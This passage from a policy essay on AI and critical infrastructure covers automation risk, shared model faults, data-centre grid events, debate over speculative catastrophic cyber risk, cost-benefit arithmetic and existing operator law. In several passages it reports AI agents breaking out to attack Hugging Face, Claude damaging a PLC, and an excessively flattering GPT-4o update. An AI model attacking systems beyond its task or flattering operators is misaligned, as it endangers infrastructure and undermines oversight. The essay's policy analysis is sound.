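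Loss of manual skill takes longer to notice because it does no harm until the automation stops. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at that altitude after losing their speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Water treatment is slower and more forgiving than flying, but operators still need manual skills. Braham recovered from the July 2026 attack in about 90 minutes because its staff could isolate and restart the plant themselves. A town that leaves such work to AI for ten years may have nobody who can do it. CISA recommends training, including practice in checking the AI against other sensors and people's own senses.

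An update can change how a model behaves at every site that uses it. When a vendor runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the old version overnight, and a utility that tested the old version may not know that its tests are out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The update didn't interrupt anyone's power or water, but a control room assistant with the same flaw could agree with an operator who has misread a gauge.

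Operators who refuse updates still face a problem, because a model that never changes will drift. CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new plant data, watch for changes that affect safety, and test systems on separate equipment before putting them into production. This advice is sensible, but following all of it takes more staff time than many small utilities have. For an LLM, the developer could make the job easier by announcing changes and keeping the old version available while customers test the new one. Frontier developers have more power to prevent this failure than any other described here.

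### One fault at many sites

Infrastructure planners usually expect failures to be scattered, so that a neighbouring utility can lend crews and spare parts. Suppose that 100 utilities each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and that their failures are independent. The chance that exactly k of them fail is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k utilities from 100. Adding up the values from k = 20 to k = 100 gives about 2.5 × 10^−20, or roughly 2 in 10^20. That will never happen.

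Now suppose all 100 depend on one model, and a fault with a 1 per cent yearly chance disables them all. The chance that 20 or more fail in the same year is then 1 in 100. But the average is one failure a year in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at averages would see no difference.

Independent failures would also be easier to detect from experience than a shared fault. With independent failures, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given year, and utilities can learn from each other's mistakes. The shared fault causes no trouble in 99 years out of 100, on average, so a clean record over the first few years of AI use is very weak evidence that this risk is low.

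Air traffic control had a shared failure of this kind in November 2026, though no AI was involved. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that a technician forced through the installation of a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line it was meant to use. The router flooded the network with messages, and radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. The US aviation regulator stopped flights nationwide, the longest such stop since September 2001. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router. L3Harris had done similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, which shows that a long run of successes can be weak evidence against a rare shared fault.

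The calculation with 100 utilities assumes that none of them can run without the model. Utilities are usually less dependent than that, and switching to manual operation can make a widespread outage much less likely. Suppose the yearly chance of the shared fault is still 1 per cent, but each utility has an independent 90 per cent chance of switching in time. The fault would then interrupt service at ten utilities on average, and the yearly chance of an interruption at 20 or more would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50,000. If the chance of switching in time were 80 per cent, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 185.

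These numbers are illustrative, but the chance of a mass failure does rise steeply as manual skill declines. Doubling the fault rate would only double that chance, whereas a modest decline in manual skill across the sector raises it more than 250-fold. The fallbacks also have to be independent of each other and of the fault. In the air traffic failure, controllers had problems on both their primary and backup lines. If 100 utilities all plan to call the same contractor when the AI stops, most of them don't have a fallback.

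Two utilities that buy from different vendors can still rely on the same LLM, and they may not know it. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI to ensure that one component's failure doesn't spread through the whole system. No single operator can run that test, because it sees only its own contracts. A model developer knows its direct customers but may not know which of them have built its model into a product for water plants. Someone would have to combine the operators' contracts with the developers' customer records.

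### Advice to operators

The 2025 guidance's strongest warning is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual operation. The thresholds are probably the better protection, because a device such as a float switch can cut power to a pump even if nobody has noticed a problem. A person overseeing the AI may defer to a wrong recommendation, and CISA cautions that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before staff notice.

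The agencies don't oppose AI in plants. Their worked example is a hypothetical company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. Fewer breakdowns also improve safety, and a rule that scared operators away from such tools would sacrifice that benefit. The only risk they list in the example is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed fault seems more serious, particularly if the company has cut back routine inspections because it trusts the model.

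Much of CISA's advice concerns vendors. The agency wants operators to demand details of the AI in each product, including where the vendor hosts the models, and the ability to switch AI features off. It also wants vendors to tell customers when they discover that the AI can give improper advice. A national grid company can write these terms into a contract, but a town with one part-time IT contractor probably can't, and vendors can refuse because the guidance is voluntary.

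This is the best argument for putting some legal duties on suppliers of AI to infrastructure. The duty would fall first on the company that sells the product, because it knows what the product is for. If the product runs on an LLM, that company needs the model's developer to tell it about known limits and coming changes, and a fairly narrow disclosure duty could require this. The developer wouldn't have to predict how its model would behave in every plant.

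In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, Pendleton and colleagues argue that federal and state governments and businesses should act before AI becomes too deeply embedded to change cheaply. They drew on a year of research and on established ways of safely introducing new technology into critical systems. They warn that while a faulty model at a bank may produce an unnecessary fraud alert, a faulty control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

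The argument about timing is persuasive for equipment that stays in service for decades, as many industrial controllers do, but less so for an office assistant that a utility can cancel at the end of the month. It also supports resilience in general, from whoever is best placed to provide it. A rule that every plant must be able to run without its AI would address much of this concern without placing any duty on model developers.

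### Data centres as a load on the grid

AI and infrastructure depend on each other, as Pendleton and colleagues point out, because AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. Data centres have already caused trouble on the grid in Virginia, where they are concentrated.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line, according to an *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it, which is normal because many faults clear themselves. This one persisted, so the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of its normal level.

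Data centres have batteries that take over when the voltage drops, and many return to grid power almost immediately after a single brief dip. Some also count the dips, and typically switch to their backup supply after three within a minute and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and roughly 1,260 MW of demand disappeared at that moment and stayed off for hours, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate points of demand, none larger than 85 MW. This was another shared fault, in which many sites with similar settings reacted to one event.

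A sudden loss of demand can harm a grid, just as a loss of generation can. Power stations produce more than customers use, so frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines. In a 2024 incident, frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it. NERC judged that neither had reached a dangerous level but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

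Data centres in the same area again dropped about 1,500 MW of demand on 17 February 2025. In a third event, on 22 July 2026, another line failed and data centres using 2,970 MW began to disconnect, according to PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the total at approximately 3,800 MW, about 4 per cent of the demand on its system at the time. It restored the required balance within nine minutes, against a limit of 30. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such load transfer PJM had experienced and said it probably happened because the data centres failed to ride through the voltage disturbance.

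AI matters here only as a source of electricity demand. The batteries and their controls responded to voltage, and would have done so whatever the servers were running. NERC's review does not mention AI, and it notes similar incidents with cryptocurrency mines and with oil and gas sites. Testing a model's behaviour would not have revealed the problem, nor would safeguards on its answers have prevented it. A developer that owns data centres could reasonably face rules on how they connect to the grid, but those rules would apply to it as a large electricity customer, as they would to cryptocurrency miners.

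Regulators have started work on those rules. Data centres are not yet subject to NERC's reliability standards, but on 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing loads and submit the first of them by 31 December. The first set will not include a requirement for how large a voltage disturbance a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

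## Whether catastrophic harm is too speculative to regulate

Regulators writing rules for data centres can study three large disconnections, but a legislature that wants to prevent an AI-caused infrastructure catastrophe has no publicly confirmed case to study and must rely on a scenario. Critics say a scenario is too weak a basis for imposing costs on an industry. Whether they are right depends on how well supported each part of the scenario is and how much the proposed duty would cost.

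### The scenario argument

The argument has five premises:

1. AI models will supply attack skill that is now scarce.
2. Many targets will stay weak.
3. Someone will want to cause serious damage, or an AI agent will cause it unprompted.
4. The failure will cascade to other services.
5. Recovery will be slow enough for the losses to become enormous.

Advocates conclude that the law should make developers take precautions before this happens.

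In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) warned that malicious people could attempt "massive infrastructural sabotage and disable power grids, financial networks, and other critical systems". He compared the possible losses with those from Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and thought an AI-enabled attack could be worse. He didn't describe how an attacker would carry it out.

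In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute wrote that when frontier AI goes wrong at scale, "it can cause mass casualties or cripple critical infrastructure". Its only example was help with a bioweapon, which supports the claim about casualties better than the one about infrastructure. Its model bill would treat "significant disruption of critical infrastructure" as catastrophic in itself, alongside 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Friedman and the institute both want developers to pay for catastrophes, which would push them towards safeguards without the law specifying any.

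Some developers accept much of the scenario, but people who agree about the danger can still disagree about who should have to address it. In August 2026 Ynet reported on an open letter in which more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned that a wave of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water facilities and internet infrastructure could begin within months. The requests Ynet lists include public funding for defence and early access to the best models for vetted defenders during major attacks, but not a legal duty on developers.

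### How well the premises hold up

In August 2026, US agencies warned about AI-generated scripts that attack Siemens controllers. They said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, and called this "an active threat" rather than a theoretical risk. The warning strongly supports the premise about skill, but only for small attacks, because breaking into an exposed controller takes much less skill than causing a catastrophe.

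The best analysis of a very large attack is *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the non-profit research centre GovAI. GovAI estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage, or about $143 per person per day. The estimate looks reasonable, because the earlier example of a two-day blackout comes to $115 per person per day, at $10 per kWh and 2.5 people per household.

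According to GovAI, a week without power for 100 million people would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut power to 225,000 customers for at most six hours, or 1.35 million customer-hours. The week-long outage would total 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much. Counting every person served by each Ukrainian meter would narrow the gap, but it would still be very large.

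To cause a nationwide blackout, attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI found that they lack the operational capacity to do this, rather than any single technical skill. A model that writes better exploits doesn't give attackers that capacity, but a large group of agents might. OpenAI's agents divided the attack on Hugging Face among themselves, which is a small sign that AI could help with coordination too. However, they attacked one company's online systems, and a nationwide blackout would require them to handle different equipment at each site.

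Skill matters more for computer worms, which spread from machine to machine without help. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, and finds that the main bottleneck is an "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that gives control of a machine without its user doing anything. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published several that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the skill premise, and it supports the premise, since attackers quickly used exploits they no longer had to develop themselves.

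AI may be close to supplying the same ingredient. Halstead and Righetti report that in Anthropic's tests on a set of Firefox flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Nobody outside Anthropic had verified this, and no single exploit that Anthropic reported met all the criteria for an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti still couldn't rule out that a model as good as Mythos Preview, released with open weights and no safeguards, would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit after three months of full-time work.

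The premise that targets are weak is the best supported of the five. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article by Hammer based on agency records, reports that more than 70 per cent of the water systems the EPA inspected between September 2023 and May 2024 were violating basic cybersecurity requirements. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that some small utilities serving military bases have one person working on IT. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich, head of industrial security at Siemens Energy, predicts that AI will make this worse for a while because software makers will secure their current products and abandon older versions, which infrastructure operators tend to keep for years.

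But these are mostly small targets, and a catastrophe would require hitting large ones, or a great many small ones at once. The claim that targets are weak is a strong reason to expect more incidents like Braham's but a weaker reason to expect a national blackout.

Many people want to disrupt infrastructure. The UK and EU member states blame Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people in winter, according to Head Topics' *UK Cyber Chief Warns of AI-Powered Attacks on Critical Infrastructure by 2028*. Individuals have also been willing to do great damage when it was easy. Halstead and Righetti found that lone hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, and that they stopped mainly because better security made it too hard.

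But the actors most capable of a catastrophic grid attack are states, and GovAI thinks fear of retaliation restrains them outside open conflict. Whether they attacked would depend mostly on whether there was a war. The strongest states may already be able to carry out such an attack, so a rule that denied them access to an American model might change very little.

The threat of retaliation does not deter an agent that attacks unprompted. Simonovich calls the OpenAI and Anthropic breakouts near-misses for infrastructure, and stresses that the agents attacked as a side effect of pursuing another goal. That description is fair, but it also suggests that such agents would rarely destroy equipment on purpose, since stealing data or passwords is useful for many tasks and destroying a power transformer is useful for hardly any. An agent could still damage equipment by accident, as Claude did to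 Forescout's PLC, but a week-long blackout would require a sustained effort at many sites.

The Iberian blackout showed that cascades happen. In the Lloyd's scenario, an attack needed to disable only 10 per cent of the generators it targeted to cause a widespread blackout, the Council on Foreign Relations noted. That blackout also disrupts water supplies and transport, according to Insurance Journal. But Inc. Russia reported that many of the more than 50 officials, executives and security experts Axios interviewed in November thought the decentralised US system, with its thousands of separate power companies, could confine an attack to one region.

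The premise about slow recovery has the least support. Power came back within hours in Ukraine and by the next morning in Iberia. Simonovich's "months to recover" refers to how long companies take to discover and recover from cyber incidents, not how long their customers go without service. To cause a week-long blackout, an attacker would have to destroy hard-to-replace equipment or keep knocking the grid down while engineers restarted it, and nobody has done either.

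A rough calculation shows how much the later premises matter. Suppose that attackers certainly have the skill and can certainly find weak targets. Suppose also that in any year there is a 1 in 5 chance that someone attempts a nationwide attack, a 1 in 5 chance that the attempt cascades, and a 3 in 10 chance that recovery then takes a week. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012,

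or 1.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the premises aren't independent. An attacker who could strike hundreds of sites would make both a cascade and a slow recovery more likely. If each of those chances were 1 in 2, the result would be 5 per cent. More laboratory evidence about hacking skill would do little to settle which figure is nearer the truth.

### The objection

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through institutions that people control. They think governments should concentrate on how people use AI and mostly leave its development alone.

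Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument about misuse is that a model usually lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email could be marketing or fraud, depending on what the sender does with it, and a request to explain a controller's manual could come from a maintenance engineer or a saboteur. A developer that restricts such requests obstructs honest users, while one that allows them does little to prevent misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters and software updates, and by extension on the utility's own network.

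Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI favours defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. S&P Global reported that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a channel for infrastructure operators, the federal government and frontier AI companies to get flaws patched before attackers use them. If restrictions made models useless for finding flaws, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, defenders would lose the tool while determined attackers trained their own. A developer duty that led to such restrictions could therefore increase the risk.

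The defenders' advantage is less clear in infrastructure than in office software. A browser maker can send a fix to its users in a day, but a utility may have to stop its plant to install one. Halstead and Righetti consider the long-run effect on the balance between attack and defence unresolved, but they quote survey respondents who feared a "dangerous window of vulnerability" each time a new capability appears.

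Sceptics add that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what would happen anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it.

The second term covers everything else an attacker could use, including search engines, hired experts and rival models. Uplift concerns one attacker's abilities, while marginal risk adds up the effects on all attackers and subtracts the help defenders receive. A model can therefore score very well on a cyber range and still pose little marginal risk if an equally capable model is free to download.

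Asking whether a model adds to the risk from models already available is useful for judging a single model but misleading for a whole industry. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own adds nothing, because attackers could use the other four. Yet together the five may have added a great deal of risk. A duty on all five could therefore achieve a lot, even if a duty on only one would achieve almost nothing. But open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months on AISI's tests, and some come from developers outside the legislature's reach, so a duty on closed models may only delay attackers' access to dangerous capabilities.

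The record so far also favours the sceptics. Hammer's review, published in November 2026, found that hackers had never caused a blackout of the US grid, seized the controls of a US gas pipeline or contaminated US tap water. In the incidents officials had confirmed, the intruders relied on basic weaknesses such as shared passwords. Dragos had not seen autonomous AI disrupt infrastructure in its investigations either. Mican writes in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, a piece for the insurance modellers at Moody's, that attacks which spread to thousands of organisations are rare and that accidental outages have been increasing.

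Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and Chase bank all had disruptions in November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, Axios concluded that organisations' attempts to protect their systems against future attacks probably caused most of them. If so, hurried defensive work interrupted more services that month than any confirmed AI attack did.

Forecasters thought AI attacks on critical infrastructure were unlikely. Users of the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 4 per cent chance that a state would use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country by mid-2026. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 1 per cent chance that an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025 (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). Neither event happened, but this is only slight evidence that the risk is low, since an event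 with a 20 per cent chance would also fail to happen four times out of five.

### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" more narrowly than most people in this debate. They call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled it out. They apply the label to catastrophic misalignment but not to cyberattacks by people. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend, with disastrous results.

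On this definition, AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure aren't speculative. Attackers have cut power and shut down water plants, and some of them now use AI, so the risk is above zero and only its size is in dispute. "Speculative" better describes the risk that an agent causes a catastrophe by itself, although the evidence on that has changed since April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system prone to wild misinterpretation would fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had given them a role. That undermines the assurance that early failures will stay inside the company, but it doesn't show that such failures lead to catastrophe.

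Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of weighing uncertain disasters, which is to multiply the probability by the loss. Good probability estimates come from either a record of similar events, as with car insurance, or a precise model, as with poker. They think AI risk has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. They add that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

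This criticism is right about a $100 billion blackout. It is less convincing about computer worms, because there is a short record to estimate from. Two worms since 2009 have each caused at least $1 billion of damage, from which Halstead and Righetti estimate a yearly chance of about 13 per cent for another such worm. That estimate is based on only two events, but it is better than a guess.

### Three replies

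Advocates of regulation reply that governments often regulate before the first disaster. Congress required licences for civilian nuclear reactors in 1954, before any commercial plant in the United States had opened. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health restricted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, although nobody had been harmed. It relaxed the rules as scientists gained experience. Even Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 because it ignored where people would use a model, agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

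Some precedents show that acting early is legitimate, but in others the law followed the harm. US grid reliability standards were voluntary until Congress made them enforceable in 2005, two years after a blackout hit about 50 million people. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives is also weaker than it looks, because courts had already seen many explosions. The recombinant DNA rules are probably the best model, since regulators could loosen them easily when the fear proved exaggerated.

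Another reply is that rare, severe losses can outweigh all the ordinary ones combined. Worms fit this pattern. NotPetya caused ten times as much damage as WannaCry, the only other large worm attack since 2009. Halstead and Righetti think modest changes to the code could have raised the damage from either worm to around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because it contained an accidental kill switch.

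The worst case dominates expected harm only if probability falls more slowly than the loss grows. A $100 billion event, for example, contributes more than a $10 billion event only if it is more than a tenth as likely. GovAI considers $10 billion grid attacks qualitatively easier than $100 billion ones and recommends them as a better basis for deciding when costly precautions should begin. It calls the $100 billion scenario "poorly suited" to that purpose. The reply is mathematically sound, but for the grid it may focus attention on the wrong size of disaster.

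The most persuasive reply is that waiting is risky when AI capability advances faster than legislation, which Friedman calls the pacing problem. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold in the time it takes to bring a law from first draft to enforcement, if that takes two years. The median expert in the GovAI survey expected AI to give moderately skilled hackers elite exploits only in the early 2030s, a forecast that Halstead and Righetti now regard as conservative. Delay also matters because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

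Fast progress is a reason to start early, but also a reason to avoid detailed technical rules, which would soon be out of date. Friedman gives the example of a rule that applies only above a certain model size and misses smaller models that become just as dangerous. The pacing problem therefore most strongly supports duties that keep regulators informed, such as incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor also support these duties, listing transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers among policies that would help however AI develops. The disagreement is over duties that are expensive or restrict what developers may release.

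### A break-even calculation

A legislature that doesn't trust anyone's probability can turn the question round and ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a duty to pay for itself. Suppose that a duty costs $300 million a year and cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss by one tenth. The break-even chance is

yearly cost / (share of risk removed × loss) = $300 million / (0.1 × $100 billion) = 0.03.

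If the chance of a catastrophe is 3 per cent a year, the expected loss is $3 billion a year, and a duty that prevents a tenth of that loss saves $300 million a year. The duty is worth its cost if the chance is higher than 3 per cent.

| Case | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|
| $300 million a year, one tenth of the risk removed, $100 billion loss | 3% |
| Duty costs $30 million | 0.3% |
| Duty costs $3 billion | 30% |
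| Duty removes half of the risk | 0.6% |
| Duty removes one hundredth of the risk | 30% |
| Loss is $10 billion | 30% |
| Loss is $1 trillion | 0.3% |

A tenfold change in any input changes the answer tenfold, so each input's importance depends on how uncertain it is. The legislature has some control over the cost, since a reporting duty might cost tens of millions of dollars across a handful of companies, while a power to delay a major model could cost billions. The size of the loss is very uncertain, but larger losses are also less likely, which offsets much of that uncertainty's effect on the answer.

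The yearly chance is far less certain. Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's put its blackout scenario at 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent. Insurers use that figure as a standard benchmark to test their finances, so it shouldn't be read as a measurement. Inc. Russia reported that the investment firm Bridgewater Associates assumes a one in three chance that a cyberattack will destabilise the economy within a year. The two figures describe different events and neither is specific to AI, but taken at face value, the second is about 67 times the first. If the loss were $100 billion, a duty costing $300 million would have to remove 60 per cent of the risk to break even at the lower figure, and less than 1 per cent at the higher one. Whether a reasonably effective duty is worth its cost therefore depends on the yearly chance.

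The share of risk that a duty removes can override the probability of disaster, because that share could be zero. It equals the fraction of the risk that comes from AI multiplied by the fraction of AI-enabled attacks that the duty stops. If AI accounts for half of the risk, the duty has to stop one in five AI-enabled attacks to remove a tenth of the total risk. If attackers switch to an open-weight model, the duty stops almost none, and no probability of disaster would justify its cost. If the duty mainly hampers defenders, it increases the risk. The median respondents in the GovAI survey thought that closed models with safeguards would carry less risk than an unrestricted open-weight release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much less.

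Even a cheap duty has to reduce risk enough to justify its cost. If a $100 billion catastrophe has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $500 million a year, so removing 1 per cent of the risk is worth $5 million a year. A reporting scheme that costs $10 million a year would have to remove 2 per cent of the risk to break even. That seems achievable if reports let other developers fix the same fault, but a scheme that merely collects forms would not achieve it.

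A duty might also reduce losses that fall short of catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti's risk model implies that if many moderately skilled hackers could write elite exploits, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The $300 million duty would break even at expected losses of $3 billion a year, which is within that range. If the reporting scheme removed just 1 per cent of the added damage, it would save between $10 million and $100 million a year. The estimates rest on a survey of about 20 people and assume a model without safeguards, and much of the damage would fall outside critical infrastructure. Even so, the economic case for moderate duties is stronger for large but familiar losses than for a nationwide blackout.

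A duty that breaks even may still not be the best use of the money. Centrii, a company that sells risk assessments to energy firms, estimates that securing the batteries on the Texas grid would cost between $800 million and $2.8 billion, against damage of $12 billion to $65 billion from a coordinated attack, according to Batteries International. Spread over ten years, without interest or upkeep, the work would cost $80 million to $280 million a year. If it halved the chance of such an attack, it would break even at a yearly chance between 0.25 and 4.7 per cent. That range is not clearly better than 3 per cent, and the work would protect only one kind of equipment in one state. But it would make the batteries harder to attack whichever model the attacker used.

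Since the yearly chance is so uncertain and may be rising, a legislature could enact the expensive duties now but have them take effect only when tests show that a model has crossed a set capability level. Most of the cost would then arise only if the risk did. One candidate for that level is the capability needed for the $10 billion grid attack that GovAI describes. Choosing when to test is difficult, because a model can cross the level between one checkpoint and the next, as Claude Mythos Preview did on AISI's industrial range.

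## What existing infrastructure rules cover

The value of a new duty on developers also depends on how much of the risk existing law handles. Critics of such duties think existing law handles most of it. Utilities, banks and pipeline companies already have to protect their systems, and attacking those systems is a crime. The regulators who enforce these rules also know what a pump or a payment system can tolerate, which a regulator of AI models would have to learn.

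Hacking infrastructure is already a crime, but criminal law adds little protection against AI risks. The UK's Computer Misuse Act allows a life sentence for hacking that seriously damages human welfare or national security, so there is little room to increase the penalty. Criminal law also can't do much about attackers whose governments won't extradite them. Nobody can prosecute an AI agent, and the main US hacking statute depends on what a person did knowingly or intentionally, so a developer whose agent escapes by accident has probably committed no crime.

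That leaves the duties on operators. One way to test them is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if the operator had done everything a good rule could demand. If so, because someone else controlled the cause, operator rules leave a gap, which is a direct argument for a duty on whoever did control it. If the operator could have prevented the harm, the fault lies in a missing operator rule, weak enforcement or a shortage of money. A duty on developers might still help in those cases, but it would be an indirect way to fix problems such as an unchanged password.

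### The United States

No single US law sets security requirements for all critical infrastructure. An operator's duties depend on its industry, and electricity and water are at opposite ends of the range.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's security standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission makes them binding. They apply to companies that own or run the bulk power system, which broadly means power stations and transmission lines at 100 kilovolts or more. Each company sorts its computer systems by how badly their loss could affect the grid. It must put the more important ones behind a controlled network boundary, limit who can log in, look for security updates at least every 35 days, prepare recovery plans and manage risks from its suppliers. The requirements for low-impact systems are lighter. Auditors check compliance, and fines can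 exceed $1 million per violation per day.

The federal standards mostly don't cover local distribution, the lower-voltage network that brings power to homes, because Congress left its regulation to the states. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 broke into distribution companies, so a similar attack in the United States could largely affect equipment that the standards don't cover.

Pipelines had only voluntary security guidelines until the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then issued emergency directives to about 100 of the most important operators. In 2021 it prescribed detailed measures, and operators complained that many of them suited office computers better than pipeline controls. A year later TSA switched to setting outcomes. Each operator now has to separate its office network from its operational technology (OT), control access, watch for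 intrusions and fix security flaws, and it proposes how to do so in a plan that TSA approves. This supports the claim that regulators should know their sector, although TSA gained some of that knowledge from mistakes in its first version. The directives lapse after a year unless TSA renews them, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

Pipeline safety law also helps against cyberattacks, though that isn't its main purpose. According to Hammer, operators must rehearse a fallback to manual operation, and large new gas lines need valves that can isolate a ruptured section within 30 minutes. A rehearsed fallback protects the service whether the disruption comes from a hacker, a faulty AI model or a cut cable.

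Water has the weakest rules. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyberattacks, and to prepare an emergency response plan. Every five years, the utility certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has reviewed both, but it does not submit the assessment. The plan must include strategies for improving security, but the Act sets no minimum standard. A utility could record that a programmable logic controller (PLC) was connected to the internet with its factory password, include the repair in its plan, and still be attacked before making the repair.

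In March 2023 the EPA tried to go further without new legislation by issuing a memorandum that required states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by three security specialists, concludes that the agency lacks clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity requirements, although it can order a utility to deal with a critical flaw in an emergency.

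The duty to assess risks also does not apply to water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, such as the one in Braham (population 1,700). About 45,000 US systems are that small and roughly 4,950 are larger, so about nine in ten are exempt. The exemption is less risky than that share suggests, because the larger systems serve most of the population.

The widest US rule, which CISA has proposed under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, would require operators to report attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. It would not require any particular defence. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives the number of entities covered as about 316,000. CISA missed an October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule and then its own targets of May and September 2026, according to Infosecurity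 Magazine's *US* (2026) and Mondaq. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still there on 11 November. The rule should take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

CIRCIA therefore imposed no duty to report when attackers hit the water utilities in July. Even if the 2024 draft rule had been in force, it would probably not have covered Braham, because it applies only to water systems above the same 3,300-person threshold.

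### The European Union

The EU's rules, as written, have fewer gaps. NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive, applies to medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, which generally means those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must handle incidents, keep backups, control access and take account of weaknesses in their suppliers. Senior managers can be personally liable, and fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small town's waterworks can fall below the size limit here too. NIS2 also covers cloud companies, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT, but a company isn't covered just because it trains AI models.

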